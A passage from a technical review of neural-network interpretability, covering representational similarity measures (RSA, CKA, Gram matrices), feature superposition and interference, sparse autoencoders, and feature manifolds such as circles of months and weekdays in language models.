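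Stretching axes unequally changes both scores. Network B is network A with its first axis doubled, which lowered CKA from 1 to 0.86. Duplicating neurons has the same effect. If network A had four identical copies of its language neuron, its distances would match network B's. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling, duplication, and biased measurement among the things that affect raw RSA and CKA scores.

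Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons for accepting this sensitivity, even though the next layer can undo a stretch, as in Cain's experiment. First, a measure that ignores every invertible linear map can't compare wide layers. If a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, X is usually an invertible square matrix, and the map X⁻¹Y turns it into any other table Y. The measure would therefore give every pair of such layers the same score. Second, scale affects training. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. In their experiments, CKA identified the corresponding layers in networks with different seeds and widths, where earlier measures had failed.

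### What a linear readout can extract

The best argument for taking similarities as the units concerns what the rest of a network can do with a layer. If two layers have the same input Gram matrix, the activations of one are a rotation or reflection of the activations of the other, after padding the narrower layer with zeros. Now suppose that a later neuron, or a researcher's probe, reads a property from the layer by taking a weighted sum. Let z list the property's value on each input. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise ‖z − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², where λ is the charge for large weights. Its predictions are

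Xw = K(K + λI)⁻¹z.

The right-hand side depends on X only through K. Two layers with the same Gram matrix therefore support the same linear readouts of every property, with weights of the same norm, including properties no one has looked for. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* makes the equivalent point about the full table of distances between inputs.

Stretching matters only because the readout is penalized for large weights. With λ = 4, a readout from network A recovers both language and truth at half their actual size. A readout from network B recovers truth at half size but language at 0.8, because a coordinate with more spread needs smaller weights. With λ = 0, the readouts recover both properties exactly from both networks. The Gram matrix therefore reflects how easily a property can be read, as well as whether it can be read at all.

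Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, showed that three methods neuroscientists use to test hypotheses about brain activity all use the same matrix. They call this matrix G, the second moment of the activity profiles. G is the input Gram matrix divided by the number of neurons. It differs from the coordinate-by-coordinate second-moment matrix, which averages over inputs instead of neurons. The three methods use G as follows.

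- Encoding models predict each neuron's responses from a table of features M. Once the researcher assumes a covariance Ω for the feature weights, the model predicts that G = MΩMᵀ.
- Pattern-component models take a proposed G and compute how likely the recorded data would be if it were correct.
- RSA uses squared distances, which follow from G as Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢₖ + Gₖₖ. Conversely, the distances determine G once the mean activation is set to zero.

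Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte also prove that, if the noise is Gaussian and equal across neurons, the quality of the best linear readout of a property f depends only on fᵀGf. In the example, this value is 8 for truth in both networks, while for language it is 8 in A and 32 in B. The proof assumes that the readout can use every neuron. The readout of a neuron connected to only part of the population would also depend on how concentrated the information is, which cannot be determined from G. This assumption is a serious restriction in a brain but probably a milder one in a transformer, where later layers can read every coordinate of the residual stream.

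The equation G = MΩMᵀ matters to the dispute with the individual-feature view because many different tables of features, with suitable weights, produce the same G. When an encoding model wins a comparison, a model with other features would therefore have done equally well, and Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte warn against reading meaning into the particular features chosen. Peng and colleagues would choose the sparsest list. That choice is compatible with the geometry, because the Gram matrix fixes the activations up to rotation, and rotating them rotates a sparse dictionary's directions but leaves its strengths unchanged. However, the geometry gives no reason to think that the network uses the sparsest list.

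Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect readouts to CKA itself. They take a target z, with one number per input, and find the weighted sum in each network that agrees with it best, subject to a charge on the size of the weights. The best readouts are proportional to Kz and Lz, so their agreement is proportional to

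zᵀKLz.

Averaging this agreement over targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs gives Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the numerator of CKA. Linear CKA is therefore the average agreement between two networks' best readouts, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the example, language contributes 64 of the numerator's 80 and truth contributes 16. If the penalty is on the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, the same calculation gives a measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which is unaffected by stretching. Penalizing both gives ridge regression and a distance called GULP.

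Agreement averaged over all targets can hide how well two models agree on a particular target. Harvey and colleagues show that the best and worst agreement over all targets of a fixed size are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2, which are easy to compute. A researcher who wants to know whether two models represent falsehood in the same way could calculate zᵀKLz with falsehood as the target z, instead of relying on the average.

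They also compare readouts with the Procrustes distance, the distance that remains after rotating one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible. When the Procrustes distance is small, the average difference between readouts must be small too. But the average difference can be small while the Procrustes distance is large if the two Gram matrices differ slightly in a great many directions, so Procrustes is the stricter test.

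These theorems are all about linear readouts on a given set of inputs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity measures in neuroscience, notes that RSA and CKA were never meant to show that two systems use the same mechanism. It cites experiments by Avitan and Golan (2025) in which the model that scored highest by linear readout was often not the one that had generated the data.

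### Similarities inside a single prompt

The inputs can also be the tokens of one prompt. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, takes this approach to multiple-choice questions. At each layer, Eliasof subtracts the mean activation over the prompt's tokens, takes the dot product of every pair of centred activations and divides by the number of dimensions. The result, called a token covariance map, is a centred input Gram matrix apart from the division. Each row corresponds to one token, so a researcher can see how strongly the tokens of one answer option are related to those of another.

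The maps' eigenvalues show how spread out a prompt is. If pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the total, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Effective rank is 5 when there are five equal eigenvalues and close to 1 when a single eigenvalue dominates. Across 14 models and 12 benchmarks, it started high, fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose again. After the minimum, relations between the question and the options, and among the options, reappeared in the maps. Eliasof calls this pattern "compress-then-compare". It is absent in untrained models and develops during training.

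The timing fits that description. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum came about 11% of the way through the network, and the model's preference for the correct answer was clearest at about 74%. But compression doesn't seem to be specific to choosing. When Eliasof replaced the instruction to choose with a neutral instruction to inspect the same text, the compressed layers stayed almost the same. Replacing the options with placeholders kept the compression but weakened the later relations among the options. The late stage is therefore better evidence of comparison than the early one.

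Eliasof tested the compressed stage with two interventions. The first kept only the strongest eigenvectors of a layer's map, either a quarter or half as many as there are tokens, and discarded the rest of the activations. This disrupted the final layer's relations among options more when applied at the compressed layer than when applied three layers earlier or later. Because the outcome was also geometric, the test mainly links the geometry of an earlier layer to that of the final layer.

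In the second intervention, which measured the model's choice of answer, Eliasof swapped one answer option for another of the same length, ran the new prompt, and copied only the replacement's activations into the original run at the compressed layer. The replacement became the model's top choice in about one in ten examples. Its gain exceeded that of the control in 70 of 72 planned comparisons, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. This is good evidence that the activations at that depth affect the choice. But the intervention copied whole activations, including every feature direction in them, so it can't show that the similarities caused the effect.

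The compression also does not by itself favour maps of tokens over other descriptions. The coordinate-by-coordinate matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the token map, and Eliasof confirms that the spectrum of the activations shows the same minimum. In a comparison of several measures, the simple rank of the activations best predicted a model's capability. The token map's advantage is that it shows which parts of the prompt are related.

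The "Gram lens" is a similar picture for protein language models, which read chains of amino acids much as other models read words. It subtracts the mean activation, scales each activation to length one and displays all the dot products as an image. Different kinds of feature leave different marks in such an image. A feature that is simply on or off brightens every pair of positions at which it is on, which makes a grid. A pair of features that vary as cos θi and sin θi along the chain contributes

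cos θi cos θj + sin θi sin θj = cos θ(i − j),

which depends only on how far apart the two positions are, and so makes diagonal stripes.

In the protein model ESM-C, long alpha helices (coiled stretches of a protein) show stripes that repeat every seven amino acids. SAE latents from a related model also respond to helices, but a researcher would have to find every relevant latent to reconstruct the whole pattern. The image shows the pattern at once, but not which features produce it. The image can also reflect the protein more than the model. If a protein contains the same long segment twice, even a model that assigns a random vector to each distinct short stretch of amino acids will produce a diagonal stripe.

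### Choice of inputs, small samples and large components

A similarity score describes two systems on a particular set of inputs, and it can differ on another set. When Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla repeated their analysis on two other collections of brain scans, the same brain areas appeared, but the full two-route pattern required images rich in scenes and social content. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small language models, five each on English stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code. On one set of sentences, the geometry of the story models correlated with brain data at up to 0.14, while no type of code model exceeded 0.07. On two other sets, the machine-code models had the highest correlation. In safety work, for example, inputs that contain no lies can't show whether two models represent lying in the same way.

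Small samples inflate CKA. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* attributes to Murphy and colleagues (2024) the finding that CKA moves towards its maximum when inputs are few and dimensions many. The simplest case is two layers of unrelated random noise, each with p coordinates, compared on n inputs. Their expected CKA is roughly

p/(p + n).

For two unrelated layers with 4,096 coordinates each, CKA is about 0.98 when computed on 100 inputs and 0.04 when computed on 100,000. The diagonals of the Gram matrices inflate the score. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so in both layers each input resembles only itself, which makes the two matrices similar.

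Kornblith and colleagues point to an estimator by Song and colleagues (2007) that removes this bias from the sum in CKA's numerator. The estimator sets the diagonals to zero and corrects the centring to match. Using it in both the numerator and the denominator gives a debiased CKA, which is close to zero on average for unrelated layers.

RSA omits the diagonal, so it avoids this problem, but it has two others. The first is that noise in brain recordings makes every distance look larger than it is. Neuroscientists often correct for this by multiplying differences measured in one session by the same differences measured in another, which cancels the noise on average. A network without randomness gives the same activations every time, so it does not need this correction. The second problem affects both networks and brains. A hundred inputs yield 4,950 pairs, but each input appears in 99 of them,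 so a significance test that treats the pairs as independent will give p-values that are far too small.

Large components are a harder problem because more data does not help. Distances depend mainly on the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose that in one network the language coordinate is three times as large as the truth coordinate, and that a second network has the same language coordinate but no truth coordinate. On the four statements above, CKA between the two networks is 0.994, and RSA is about the same. Yet no readout could tell true statements from false ones in the second network. RSA and CKA can miss a difference in any property that accounts for little of a layer's variance, as deception may.

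Real models can come close to this situation. Eliasof cites earlier work showing that a few coordinates with extreme values can dominate both cosine and Euclidean similarity in transformers. In Parra's experiment, machine-code models trained from different seeds had an average CKA of 0.86, almost as high as the 0.90 among story models. But their activations on the English test sentences varied in only about three effective dimensions, compared with about 26 for the story models. To check the RSA results, Parra removed the largest principal components and repeated the comparison. The story models still scored higher than the code models.

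Scores can also be misleadingly low. Under superposition, overlapping feature directions distort them. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated input Gram matrices. *Contravariance Theory* proposes removing duplicate neurons and differences of scale before comparing networks. A cruder remedy is to give every direction the same spread, as CCA in effect does, but small components then count as much as large ones. Kornblith and colleagues point out that two networks that match only in their largest components therefore get the same score as two that match only in their smallest.

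## The view that relations between features are the units

Researchers who hold this view accept that activations contain features, but they want an explanation to include the feature Gram matrix WᵀW and the co-activation matrix E[zzᵀ] as well as a list of the features.

### Textures from correlations

Images provide the most vivid evidence that relations can carry a great deal of information. A texture such as gravel or woven cloth looks much the same in every part of a picture, so a good description of it should not depend on where anything is. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, built such a description from VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. Each layer of VGG-19 has a number of channels, and each channel applies one learned filter at every position in the image. If F_ik is the response of channel i at position k, the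 description of a layer is the matrix

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk.

An entry in the Gram matrix is large when two channels respond strongly in the same places. Up to scale, the matrix is the layer's uncentred second-moment matrix, computed over the positions in one image. If each channel counts as a feature, it is also a co-activation matrix.

Gatys and colleagues started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until its matrices matched those of a real texture. Matching only the lowest layer produced something close to noise, while matching every layer up to the fourth pooling stage produced textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. The method failed on a network with the same architecture and random weights, so it depends on what the channels have learned to detect. The method also had trouble with very regular patterns such as brick walls.

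It is less clear how much of this success is due to the relations. Gatys and colleagues got interesting textures by matching only the average responses of 1,024 channels, a first-order description. Matching the matrices for the same layers worked better, but those matrices have about 177,000 distinct entries. A compressed version with about 10,000 lost little quality, but that is still about ten times as many numbers as the averages.

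The matrices also kept most of the network's information about objects. A linear classifier given only the matrix from the last pooling layer had the right object among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network, so discarding all the positions lowered accuracy only slightly. However, the diagonal of the matrix contains each channel's total squared response, so the classifier may have relied on single channels more than on pairs.

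In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues tested whether distances between these matrices correspond to differences that people notice. They used 12 networks and 5,640 images that people had labelled with 47 texture words, such as "striped", "bumpy" and "woven". An algorithm grouped the images into 47 clusters by the similarity of their matrices. Knowing an image's cluster gave at most about 2.7 bits of information about its label, out of a possible 5.5.

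This result is compatible with the earlier one, because two images with the same matrices can look alike even if the distance between two different matrices poorly predicts how different the images look. The clustering gave the most weight to the largest entries, and a trained classifier might have recovered more. De Paolis and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's texture score and Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. With only 12 networks, though, a correlation would have needed to exceed about 0.58 to be significant.

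Some of the mismatch may come from the networks. In a follow-up study, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), 51 people saw three textures for a fifth of a second and picked the odd one out. The activations of three vision transformers predicted people's performance better than VGG-19's did. The comparison used activations directly, without Gram matrices, so it doesn't show whether second-order descriptions of transformers would also do better.

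### What a perfect list would omit

The case for relations in language models starts with a thought experiment in which an SAE reconstructs every activation exactly and all its latents have accurate descriptions. A researcher gives a colleague these descriptions and a record of which features are active on which inputs, and the colleague tries to build an equivalent activation space. The superposition hypothesis requires only that the feature directions be spread out enough to keep interference low, so the colleague picks any set of nearly perpendicular directions.

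The copy has all the same features but not their arrangement. Engels and colleagues found that real language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle. The copy has no such circle, so a later layer that relied on the order would stop working. The researcher could also hand over the SAE's decoder, which fixes every direction, but the decoder is a large table of unexplained numbers, just as the network's weights were. On this argument, the superposition hypothesis does not cover the placement of features, which needs its own explanation.

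A defender of superposition can reply that the dot products between all pairs of directions fix the arrangement up to a rotation, so adding these dot products (the feature Gram matrix) to the hypothesis would leave nothing out. The mathematics is right, but the defender has then conceded the main point, that relations are part of the explanation.

A more damaging reply is that striking shapes may be rare. When Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,000 clusters of SAE latents from the language model Mistral 7B, only the weekdays and the months seemed clearly interesting. They inspected flat projections by eye, so they may have missed shapes that need more dimensions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched the SAE directions of Gemma 2 2B for parallelograms, such as the one that would appear if the step from Austria to Vienna matched the step from Switzerland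 to Bern. Their first search found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, the shapes became much clearer after they removed irrelevant directions, such as one for word length.

Li and colleagues found stronger evidence of order on a larger scale. They recorded which of about 16,000 latents were active in the same stretches of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents, and grouped the latents by this co-occurrence alone. The groups occupied different regions of activation space. Latents for mathematics and code, for example, lay together. The match between these groups and clusters based on direction was 954 standard deviations above chance. This rules out chance as the explanation, but with so many latents even a loose relationship could produce a figure this large.

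### The frame operator

Ivanov and colleagues want to describe the whole arrangement at once instead of pair by pair. Their main example adds the two sides of a coin to rock, paper and scissors, which makes five features in three dimensions:

W = [[½, ½, −1, 0, 0], [√3/2, −√3/2, 0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0, 1, −1]].

The columns are rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails, in that order. The first three form a triangle in a plane, and the last two point in opposite directions along a third axis. The feature Gram matrix has −½ for each pair of hand signs, −1 for heads and tails, and 0 for every pair that mixes the two games. The two blocks are obvious with five features in a convenient order, but nobody would see them with thousands of features in random order.

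Ivanov and colleagues therefore multiply the matrices the other way round, which gives the frame operator

WWᵀ = Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Because this is a sum over features, their order makes no difference. The first diagonal entry is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5, the second is ¾ + ¾ = 1.5, and the third is 1 + 1 = 2. The only off-diagonal products that are not zero are √3/4 and −√3/4, which cancel. So

WWᵀ = [[1.5, 0, 0], [0, 1.5, 0], [0, 0, 2]],

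and the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The eigenspace for 1.5 is the plane of the triangle, and the eigenspace for 2 is the coin's axis.

Eigenspaces of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are always perpendicular. If P_e wᵢ is the part of direction wᵢ that lies in eigenspace e, then

wᵢ·wⱼ = Σ_e (P_e wᵢ)·(P_e wⱼ),

because parts from different eigenspaces have a dot product of zero. Two features can therefore interfere only through an eigenspace that they share. Rock interferes with paper but has no effect on the reading of heads.

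The spectral measure of a feature is the share of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace. Rock has all of its squared length at eigenvalue 1.5. A direction halfway between rock and heads would have half at 1.5 and half at 2, so it could interfere with features from both games.

The eigenspaces show only where interference is possible. Three perpendicular unit vectors, for example, share one eigenspace but never interfere. Eigenvalues can also coincide by accident. If heads and tails each had a squared length of 0.75, the third diagonal entry would be 1.5 too, and the two games would merge into one eigenspace even though they were still unrelated.

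Recovering the full geometry requires a further condition, called capacity saturation. The share of a dimension that feature i has to itself is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i. For rock this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and for heads it is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The five shares add up to 3, the number of dimensions, so no capacity is left over. Ivanov and colleagues prove that every feature then lies in a single eigenspace, and that the features in each eigenspace spread evenly over it. The eigenvalues and eigenspaces of the two matrices are then enough to classify the shape.

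They have verified saturation only in toy models. In 3,200 training runs of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues introduced, the shares added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. Even there, a few features spread over many eigenspaces when features were rarely active, as researchers expect them to be in language models.

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related, from incidental interference, where a network reuses dimensions for unrelated features that are rarely active together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. The frame operator doesn't show which kind is present. Toy networks also arrange independent features in triangles and opposite pairs, so without information about when the features are active, a triangle isn't evidence that a network treats three features as related.

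### Constructive interference and the circle of months

Prieto and colleagues supply that information with their word-compressing networks, whose true features they know. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common words such as prepositions. Each training example covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and consists of 10,000 numbers, with a 1 for every word that appears and a 0 for every word that doesn't. The network, an autoencoder, has m numbers in which to store them. Its reading of word i is

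f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if the word appears and bᵢ is a learned offset. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The directions here need not have length one, which turns out to be important.

Suppose two words always appear together and the network has one dimension for both. It can represent each word with a vector of length 1/√2, with both vectors pointing the same way. When the words appear, each word's reading gets ½ from its own signal and ½ from the other word's interference, which adds up to the correct value of 1. If one word appeared alone, both readings would be ½, and the reading for the absent word would be a false alarm, which a negative offset and the ReLU could suppress.

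The shared solution also has smaller weights. Its squared weights add up to 1, whereas those of two separate directions of length one would add up to 2. The same holds at larger scale if the covariance of the words is low-rank, meaning that m principal components account for nearly all the variation. The best linear solution projects the data onto those components, and its squared weights add up to m. If a network instead gives every feature a direction of length one and uses the ReLU to filter out interference, the total is close to the number of features. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, that is up to 10,000 instead of 1,000. Weight decay, a common training rule that penalises squared weights, therefore favours constructive interference.

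Prieto and colleagues' experiments fit this account. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and came back when the training included weight decay. The network could hardly represent "Beatles" when the word was its only input, but in real passages containing it, the surrounding words improved the reading 81% of the time.

The months show how a shape can emerge from these statistics. In the Wikipedia text, January appears more often with December and February than with August. Suppose the co-occurrence of months a and b depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and call it c(a − b). Then

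Σ_b c(a − b) cos(2πb/12) = λ cos(2πa/12), with λ = Σ_k c(k) cos(2πk/12),

and the same equation holds with sines in place of the cosines of a and b. One full wave around the year is therefore an eigenvector of the co-occurrence matrix, in both its cosine and its sine form, and the two have the same eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is large when neighbouring months appear together much more often than distant ones. A network that keeps the leading components gives month a the coordinates cos(2πa/12) and sin(2πa/12), which is a point on a circle.

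Prieto and colleagues found this circle both in the word data and in the directions the network had learned. "Christmas" lay on the same side as December. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, because their directions are spread all the way around the circle.

A network's geometry also depends on its number of dimensions, not only on the correlations in its data. In a simpler experiment with 12 features whose correlations were cyclic, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs, and networks with 12 dimensions gave each feature its own axis.

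### Overlap weighted by use

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only when the features concerned are active together. For two SAE latents, they define effective interference as

I_ij = (wᵢ·wⱼ) E[zᵢzⱼ].

Effective interference multiplies each entry of the feature Gram matrix by the matching entry of the co-activation matrix. The co-activation entry depends on how often both latents are active together and how strong they are when that happens. For example, two latents with an overlap of 0.2 have an effective interference of 0.02 if they are both active on 10% of inputs and the product of their strengths averages 1 on those inputs. The score is the same if they are both active on 0.1% of inputs and the product averages 100. Latents that are never active together score zero, no matter how similar their directions are.

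The average squared length of the reconstruction is the sum of I_ij over all pairs plus each latent's own contribution. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive I_ij "constructive" because it makes the reconstruction longer. This is a weaker claim than Prieto and colleagues make with the same word, because a longer reconstruction is not necessarily more accurate.

They trained four kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents each and a target of 40 active at a time. During training, overlap across the whole dictionary rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Someone who looked only at WᵀW would have concluded that interference was getting worse. Training probably separated the directions of latents that were often active together and let the others overlap.

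Costa and Tolooshams then varied the encoder. In the most constrained version, the encoder has no offset and reads each latent along the same unit vector that the decoder uses, so it reads two active latents correctly only if their directions do not overlap. As expected, latents that were often active together ended up close to perpendicular. When the encoder had an offset, an adjustable scale or its own directions, it could correct for the overlap in other ways, and many of these pairs kept a positive overlap. With separate directions, which is the standard design, the positive and negative interactions together amounted to roughly 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction, or about 15–25% after they partly cancelled.

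These percentages show that interactions between latents are too large to ignore. SAEs trained on the same activations also arranged their latents differently depending on the encoder, so some of the geometry that researchers find with an SAE is a product of the SAE. Costa and Tolooshams point out that effective interference does not by itself establish that a pair of latents has any causal effect on behaviour.

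### Whether networks use the arrangement

The main objection to this view is that an arrangement of features may reflect the training data and play no part in the network's computation. The autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, for example, only record which words appear, yet they learn to arrange the months in a circle. Finding the same circle in a language model is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it to calculate which month comes three months after November.

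Mathematical results strengthen the objection. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that word embedding models, which assign one vector to each word, must develop such shapes if co-occurrence depends only on the interval between two months. Their predictions also match large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable that controls the statistics. For months, it could be the time of year, which would also affect how often each month appears with words like "snow". Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries. They use it to reproduce a spherical arrangement of stars and other celestial objects that earlier work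 had found in language models.

But an arrangement of features can come from the data and still be useful, as the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is. The objection shows only that we can't infer a particular computation, such as calendar arithmetic, from the arrangement's shape.

Prieto and colleagues also studied two tasks in which the data could not have produced the shape. One network learned addition on a clock face, where numbers wrap around. Another learned the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities were correlated. The first network still developed circles, and the second developed a map of the United States. When the researchers kept only the dimensions that held the circles or the map and replaced the rest with their averages, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% on addition and from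 98% to 93% on directions. When they removed those dimensions instead, accuracy fell to 3% on addition and 22% on directions.

These networks clearly use their geometry, but it is debatable whether this supports treating relations, rather than individual features, as the units. Prieto and colleagues describe the map as two features, one for each coordinate, and each circle as a sine feature and a cosine feature. Those features and their values are enough to reconstruct the shape without further information about relations. In the autoencoder's circle of months, by contrast, each month is a feature with its own direction, and a list of the twelve features does not include their order. The clearest evidence that networks use geometry therefore comes from cases where the individual-feature view can also account for it.

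Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a classifier to make mistakes, supports the relational view more directly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers several times on data with different patterns of correlation between features. When the features were uncorrelated, their arrangement varied between training runs, and the networks shared few weaknesses. When correlations linked all the features, the runs converged on nearly the same arrangement, and the networks shared nearly all their weaknesses. Correlations within pairs of features gave an intermediate result. The researchers also prove that two of their linear networks have the same weaknesses if the feature directions of one are a rotation of the other's, so in this setting the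 weaknesses depend on the relations between directions rather than on their absolute positions.

Stevinson and colleagues found similar regularities in image classifiers. The pattern of overlaps between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across training runs, depending on the dataset and layer size. This pattern is far more stable than SAE dictionaries trained with different seeds, although the comparison favors it because the class directions are already matched by label.

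The two studies found different effects of correlation on geometry. In the Wikipedia autoencoders, words that appear together have directions that overlap positively. In the small classifiers, paired features became perpendicular. The tasks probably explain the difference. An autoencoder reconstructs its input better if "December" raises its estimate for "Christmas", but a classifier that compares the evidence for two classes does worse if evidence for one also counts for the other. If so, researchers can't predict a network's geometry from a co-activation matrix without knowing how the task requires the network to use the features.

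Evidence from language models is more limited. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that models also represent how features combine, so that "surprise" has a different effect next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". Claflin trained an SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B and a second network to predict the SAE's errors from its active latents. Correcting the SAE with these predictions reduced the error by 23%. Weighted sums of latents accounted for 95.5% of the correction and products of pairs of latents for only 4.5%, and Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn the weighted sums by itself.

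Claflin also changed the strength of one learned combination and measured the effect on the model's preference for formal and emotional words. The two qualities interacted, so the effect was more than the sum of a change in formality and a change in emotion. But this finding depends on one combination and a p-value of 0.027. It also doesn't show whether the angles between features' directions matter, because it concerns how features combine. To settle that for a language model, researchers would have to change the angles while keeping each feature as easy to read as before, and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

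## The view that groups of features and curved surfaces are the units

The circle of weekdays is simpler to describe as one two-dimensional feature than as seven features or as a sine and a cosine. On this view, the unit of explanation is a subspace, a group of latents that covers it, or a manifold, which is a curve or surface along which a continuous property varies.

### Features that need more than one dimension

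Engels and colleagues argued for such features in their 2024 paper, which reported the weekday circle. Suppose Monday lies at an angle of 0 on a circle of radius 1, and each later day lies about 51 degrees further round. The value of a latent that points at Monday is the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so one latent can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. It can't reconstruct their activations either, because it can only add a multiple of one fixed direction.

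Adding the sine gives each day its own pair of coordinates. The sine and cosine could be called two features, so Engels and colleagues added a test for whether a feature is irreducible, meaning that no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. A circle passes because the cosine fixes the sine up to its sign. The map of American cities that Prieto and colleagues found in a small network probably fails, because latitude and longitude vary more or less independently, so describing the map as two features loses little.

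### An additive mixture of manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to curved features. Their model is

x = Σ_{i∈S} fᵢ(mᵢ),

where S is the small set of concepts present in the input, mᵢ is a position on the manifold for concept i, and fᵢ places that position in activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the linear hypothesis again. A single number specifies a position on a circle or a helix, but the circle takes up two dimensions of activation space and the helix three.

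To look for manifolds in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, researchers wrote prompts that vary one quantity at a time, such as the temperature outside. The activations for days formed a circle, those for years a helix and those for colours a bowl-shaped surface. When the researchers shifted an activation in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, the probabilities of the relevant next words changed smoothly. The model's output therefore depends on the position along the curve. The results are weaker evidence of how common manifolds are, because the researchers chose nine quantities they expected to have some structure. They also describe four of the nine (temperature, age, formality and sentence length) as lines, and a single direction may be adequate for a line that is nearly straight.

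### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE must preserve a manifold to reconstruct its activations well. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways it can do this, and each has its own pattern of couplings (tendencies of latents to be active together or apart).

| Regime | How the latents cover the manifold | Couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | a few latents span its subspace, and the same few are active everywhere on it | positive |
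| Shattering | each latent is active on its own short stretch | negative |
| Dilution | many latents are active on overlapping stretches, and no small group covers the whole | mixed |

They prove that capture is possible when k latents exactly span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace and any two latents in the dictionary overlap by less than 1/(2k−1). If the SAE also reconstructs the manifold well, a careful search through the dictionary finds those k latents. The overlap condition is demanding. For a circle, k is 2 and overlaps must stay below ⅓, but any three lines in a plane include two that overlap by at least ½. The theorem therefore assumes that the dictionary has no other latents in the circle's plane. Unlike a standard SAE, the search can also use negative strengths. Without them, an SAE needs at least three latents to cover a full circle centred on the origin.

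Bhalla and colleagues then tested SAEs on synthetic data with known manifolds. They placed 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, in eight shapes that included circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each test input combined four manifolds. The SAEs had 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once. Capture was best with about four active latents, and SAEs with many more showed dilution. Four manifolds together take up about ten dimensions on average, so even the best SAE, with about four active latents, could rarely have given each manifold a full set of latents.

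The researchers trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. As they used more latents to reconstruct a manifold, the share of its variance explained kept rising even when the number of latents was well above the manifold's number of dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. On the helix of years, some latents were active once every ten years, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other.

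Dilution may explain part of the instability of SAE dictionaries, since many different sets of latents can cover the same curve. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs, the latents' activity on a given manifold matched well even though their directions matched poorly. One would expect this if the manifold is stable and its division into latents is arbitrary. However, some of this agreement is unavoidable, because any SAE that reconstructs a manifold well has to preserve positions along it.

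### Finding groups from co-activation

If a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers need a way to find which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues set sᵢ to +1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents tend to be active together, or to exclude each other if it is negative. With only two latents, the coupling is

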